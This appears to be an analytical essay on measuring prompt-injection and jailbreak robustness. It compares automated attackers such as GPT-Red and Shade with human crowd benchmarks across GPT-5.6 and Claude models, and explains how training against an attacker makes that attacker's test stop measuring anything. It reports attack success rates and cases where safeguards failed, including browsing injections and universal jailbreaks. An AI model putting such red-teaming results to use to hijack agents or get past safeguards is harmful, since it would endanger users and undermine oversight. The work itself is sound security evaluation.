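A developer can check an automated attacker by seeing whether it ranks models in the same order as human attackers do. If it does, the developer can rely on it between competitions. GPT-5.6 allows a small comparison because it comes in three versions, of which Sol is the most capable and Luna the cheapest. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the success rates OpenAI published for GPT-Red's indirect injections against all three. Anthropic tested the same models on a benchmark of 1,130 human attacks from an early-2026 Gray Swan competition. The benchmark covers 28 new scenarios,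 and its attacks were chosen because they worked on many models.

| Model | GPT-Red's success rate per query | Success within 15 attempts using human attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The two tests rank the models in opposite order. With only three models, this would happen by chance one time in six, and GPT-Red's rates are close together. The columns also count different things, which can reverse a ranking by itself. The table therefore doesn't prove that GPT-Red's scores are misleading, but someone choosing the safest of these models for an email agent would pick a different one depending on the test. Running both kinds of attack on 10 or 20 models, using the same scenarios and counting method, would show which ranking to trust.

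### Why training against an attacker spoils the test

Suppose a model has 20 weaknesses. An automated attacker can find 12 of them and a crowd can find 10, including six that both find. The developer trains the model until it resists everything the automated attacker can do, and later trains it on the crowd's attacks as well.

| | Before training | After training against the program | After training on the crowd's attacks too |
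|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses the program finds | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Weaknesses the crowd finds | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Weaknesses the model has | 20 | 8 | 4 |

After the first round of training, the program finds nothing, although the model still has eight weaknesses. The crowd can find four of those, so its result is still informative. After the second round, both tests show a perfect score, but four weaknesses remain. Real training may also fix weaknesses that resemble the known ones, or introduce new ones.

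Before any training, the overlap between the two sides gives a rough estimate of the total. The crowd found six of the program's 12 weaknesses, or half. If it found half of all the weaknesses, its 10 findings imply a total of 20. In general, if the two sides find $n_1$ and $n_2$ weaknesses and $m$ of them are the same, the estimate is

$$\hat{N}=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Evaluators can estimate how many weaknesses a system has from the overlap between those a crowd finds and those an automated attacker finds. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The estimate will be too low if the same weaknesses are easy for both the crowd and the attacker to find, as some surely are. The method also works only once, because after the developer trains the system on one side's findings, the overlap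 shrinks because the training has removed weaknesses that both would have found.

### What GPT-5.6's 0.05% measures

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and then measured how often GPT-Red could still break it. In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of the attacker's direct injections, with each query to the model counted as one attempt.

To test GPT-5.6 on indirect injections it hadn't been trained on, Wallace and colleagues measured how often each attack worked, trained the model on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each kind of task, and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these held-out sets. Grading errors account for some of the failures, and many of the attacks were unusually strong. The training clearly helped with tasks the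 model hadn't seen, but the attacks on those tasks still came from the same attacker as the ones used in training.

Other tests of GPT-5.6 Sol used different attackers.

| Test | Source of the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | GPT-Red | 0.05% of queries succeeded |
| Indirect injections | GPT-Red | 3.77% of queries succeeded |
| Replay of late-2025 injections | People who attacked older models | None worked |
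| Early-2026 Gray Swan benchmark | People, in new scenarios | 3.1% at one attempt, 20.0% within 15 |
| Jailbreaks for cyberattacks | UK AI Security Institute | Universal jailbreaks in every round |

The most comparable rates, 3.77% and 3.1%, are about the same, so on these figures alone, GPT-5.6 was no weaker against people than against GPT-Red. The 0.05% and 20.0% rates can't be compared fairly, because the first is for single direct attacks and the second allows 15 tries at an indirect one.

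The comparison with the previous model is more worrying, because most of GPT-5.6's gains against GPT-Red do not seem to have carried over to the benchmark of human attacks. GPT-Red reliably broke GPT-5.5 and had much less success against GPT-5.6, but on the benchmark GPT-5.5 scored 20.8% within 15 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0%.

This evidence is only suggestive. If Anthropic averaged over the 28 scenarios, the difference of 0.8 percentage points amounts to less than a quarter of one scenario, and a benchmark this small could easily miss a moderate improvement. Anthropic also competes with OpenAI, and it tested OpenAI's models through their public interfaces, where extra safeguards may have been running. GPT-5.5 had itself been trained against early versions of GPT-Red, so its score may already include some of the benefit.

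The replay of late-2025 attacks was an easier test, because it used only old attacks aimed at tool-using agents. The early-2026 attacks were newer, and their selection favored attacks that could break several models. A developer that had seen only the replay would have thought GPT-5.6 was safe from human attackers.

Resistance to injections also didn't carry over to jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's own test of multi-turn jailbreaks. This is not surprising, because GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks.

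OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests don't cover prompt injections, so they can't show whether a crowd would find Astra's agents harder to hijack than GPT-5.6's.

### How a crowd's attacks wear out

Crowd data has the same problem once a developer trains on it. The problem may appear sooner, because a collection of human attacks is fixed, while GPT-Red can write new ones. Wallace and colleagues point out that models quickly overfit to such collections, which means they learn to resist those attacks but stay vulnerable to others.

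Anthropic has stopped reporting results on the benchmark built from the spring 2025 competition, because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. It doesn't say how much of this came from general improvement and how much from familiarity with that kind of attack, and this can't be determined from the scores. Scores reached the maximum just as quickly on one of OpenAI's tests, which uses known injections in connected apps such as email. GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9% of the attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them.

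The replacement Anthropic uses may not stay useful for long either. Claude Opus 5 scored 2.0% within 15 attempts, equivalent to about half a scenario out of 28, which leaves little room to measure the next model. Newer scenarios also make models harder to compare, because a benchmark collected partly on one model will make that model look worse. Anthropic warns against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the other models for this reason, since people had attacked it in the competition that supplied the attacks.

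Organizers can get more out of each round of attacks by first testing new models whose developers haven't seen the attacks, then releasing the attacks for training, and finally keeping them as an easy check that old weaknesses haven't returned. To do this, organizers need to run a new round before each release of the old data. Live attacks avoid the problem of developers having already seen the data, but they take time to arrange. Anthropic's earlier reports included a live bug bounty on the latest model, but the bounty for Opus 5 was still being set up when the company published its results.

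### What makes a test independent

A developer's own score is convincing to outsiders only if someone could have obtained a bad score and told them about it. That requires an attacker the model hasn't been trained against, scenarios the developer hasn't seen, and an operator from outside the company who is free to publish the results.

Anthropic's results for four Claude models, all tested without extra safeguards, show how much the choice of test can matter.

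| Model | Human attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark, within 15 attempts | Shade, coding, per attempt | Professional red-teamers' attacks, web browsing, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 3.70% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 29.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 0.93% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 31.5% |

Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Opus 5 in the first test and slightly better in the second, but in the third, the browsing attacks worked on it nearly a third of the time. Sonnet 5 was the worst of the four in the first test and the best in the other two. The tests differ in both their settings and their attackers, so it isn't clear from the table which of these caused the changes. A developer that had used only the first two tests would have missed a serious weakness in Mythos 5. Anthropic's strongest safeguards blocked every browsing attack on that model, which is a reason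 to test the whole product as well as the model.

**Unseen scenarios.** In Anthropic's coding test, Gray Swan improved Shade against earlier models in 40 scenarios, then ran it against newer models in the same scenarios. Shade had therefore been tuned to the scenarios but not to the new models, so the low rates may partly reflect attacks fitted to older ones. Reflection ran Shade throughout Beam's development, which let it fix problems early but also gave it many chances to adjust the model to that attacker. The final results would be more convincing if Gray Swan had kept some scenarios back until the end. The developers that helped design the late-2025 competition also knew at least some of its scenarios before the crowd did.

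OpenAI ran GPT-Red on its own copy of that competition, so outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of how it set up the test. OpenAI has worked with its four outside firms over many launches, so they don't have to start again with each model. But a firm that wants to be invited back has a reason not to embarrass its client. Having a different outside group run a test every few releases would help, even if the newcomers took longer to learn the system.

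OpenAI reported that the UK institute found jailbreaks in every round, although this reflects badly on the safeguards. That is a good sign, but readers get OpenAI's summary of the work. An operator who is free to publish separately can also decide which results to emphasize.

None of these four conditions requires a human attacker. A developer's own staff would fail at least one of them, while another company's automated attacker could meet them all. It is also much easier to run on every new version of the system.

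People are still needed to think of attacks and harms that neither the developer nor the outside program's designers included, and to test whether an automated score predicts what human attackers can do. Two programs built on similar language models may share the same gaps, so their agreement could be falsely reassuring.

### What the government institutes do

The British and American institutes use crowds and closed testing for different purposes. In competitions, many people attack several developers' models under the same rules, so the models can be compared. NIST says CAISI joined the analysis of the late-2025 data partly because such data can improve later security evaluations. Both institutes also helped build the early-2026 benchmark, which lets developers test new models without assembling another crowd.

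The UK institute's work on GPT-5.6 was closer to a repair process, in which the institute reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the safeguards, and the institute tried again. The institute could read the exact wording of the rules and watch the classifiers respond, so it found weaknesses that an outsider might take months to find. But the work produced no success rate that can be compared with another company's, because the same team didn't test any other model with the same access.

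The institutes could also arrange for developers to test one another's models. GPT-Red could attack Claude, and Anthropic's red-teaming programs could attack GPT models. An institute would choose the scenarios and publish the results. Neither model would have trained against the attacker it faced. OpenAI could keep GPT-Red on its own computers and send only the finished attacks, but Anthropic would have to trust OpenAI with query access to a model that might not be public yet.
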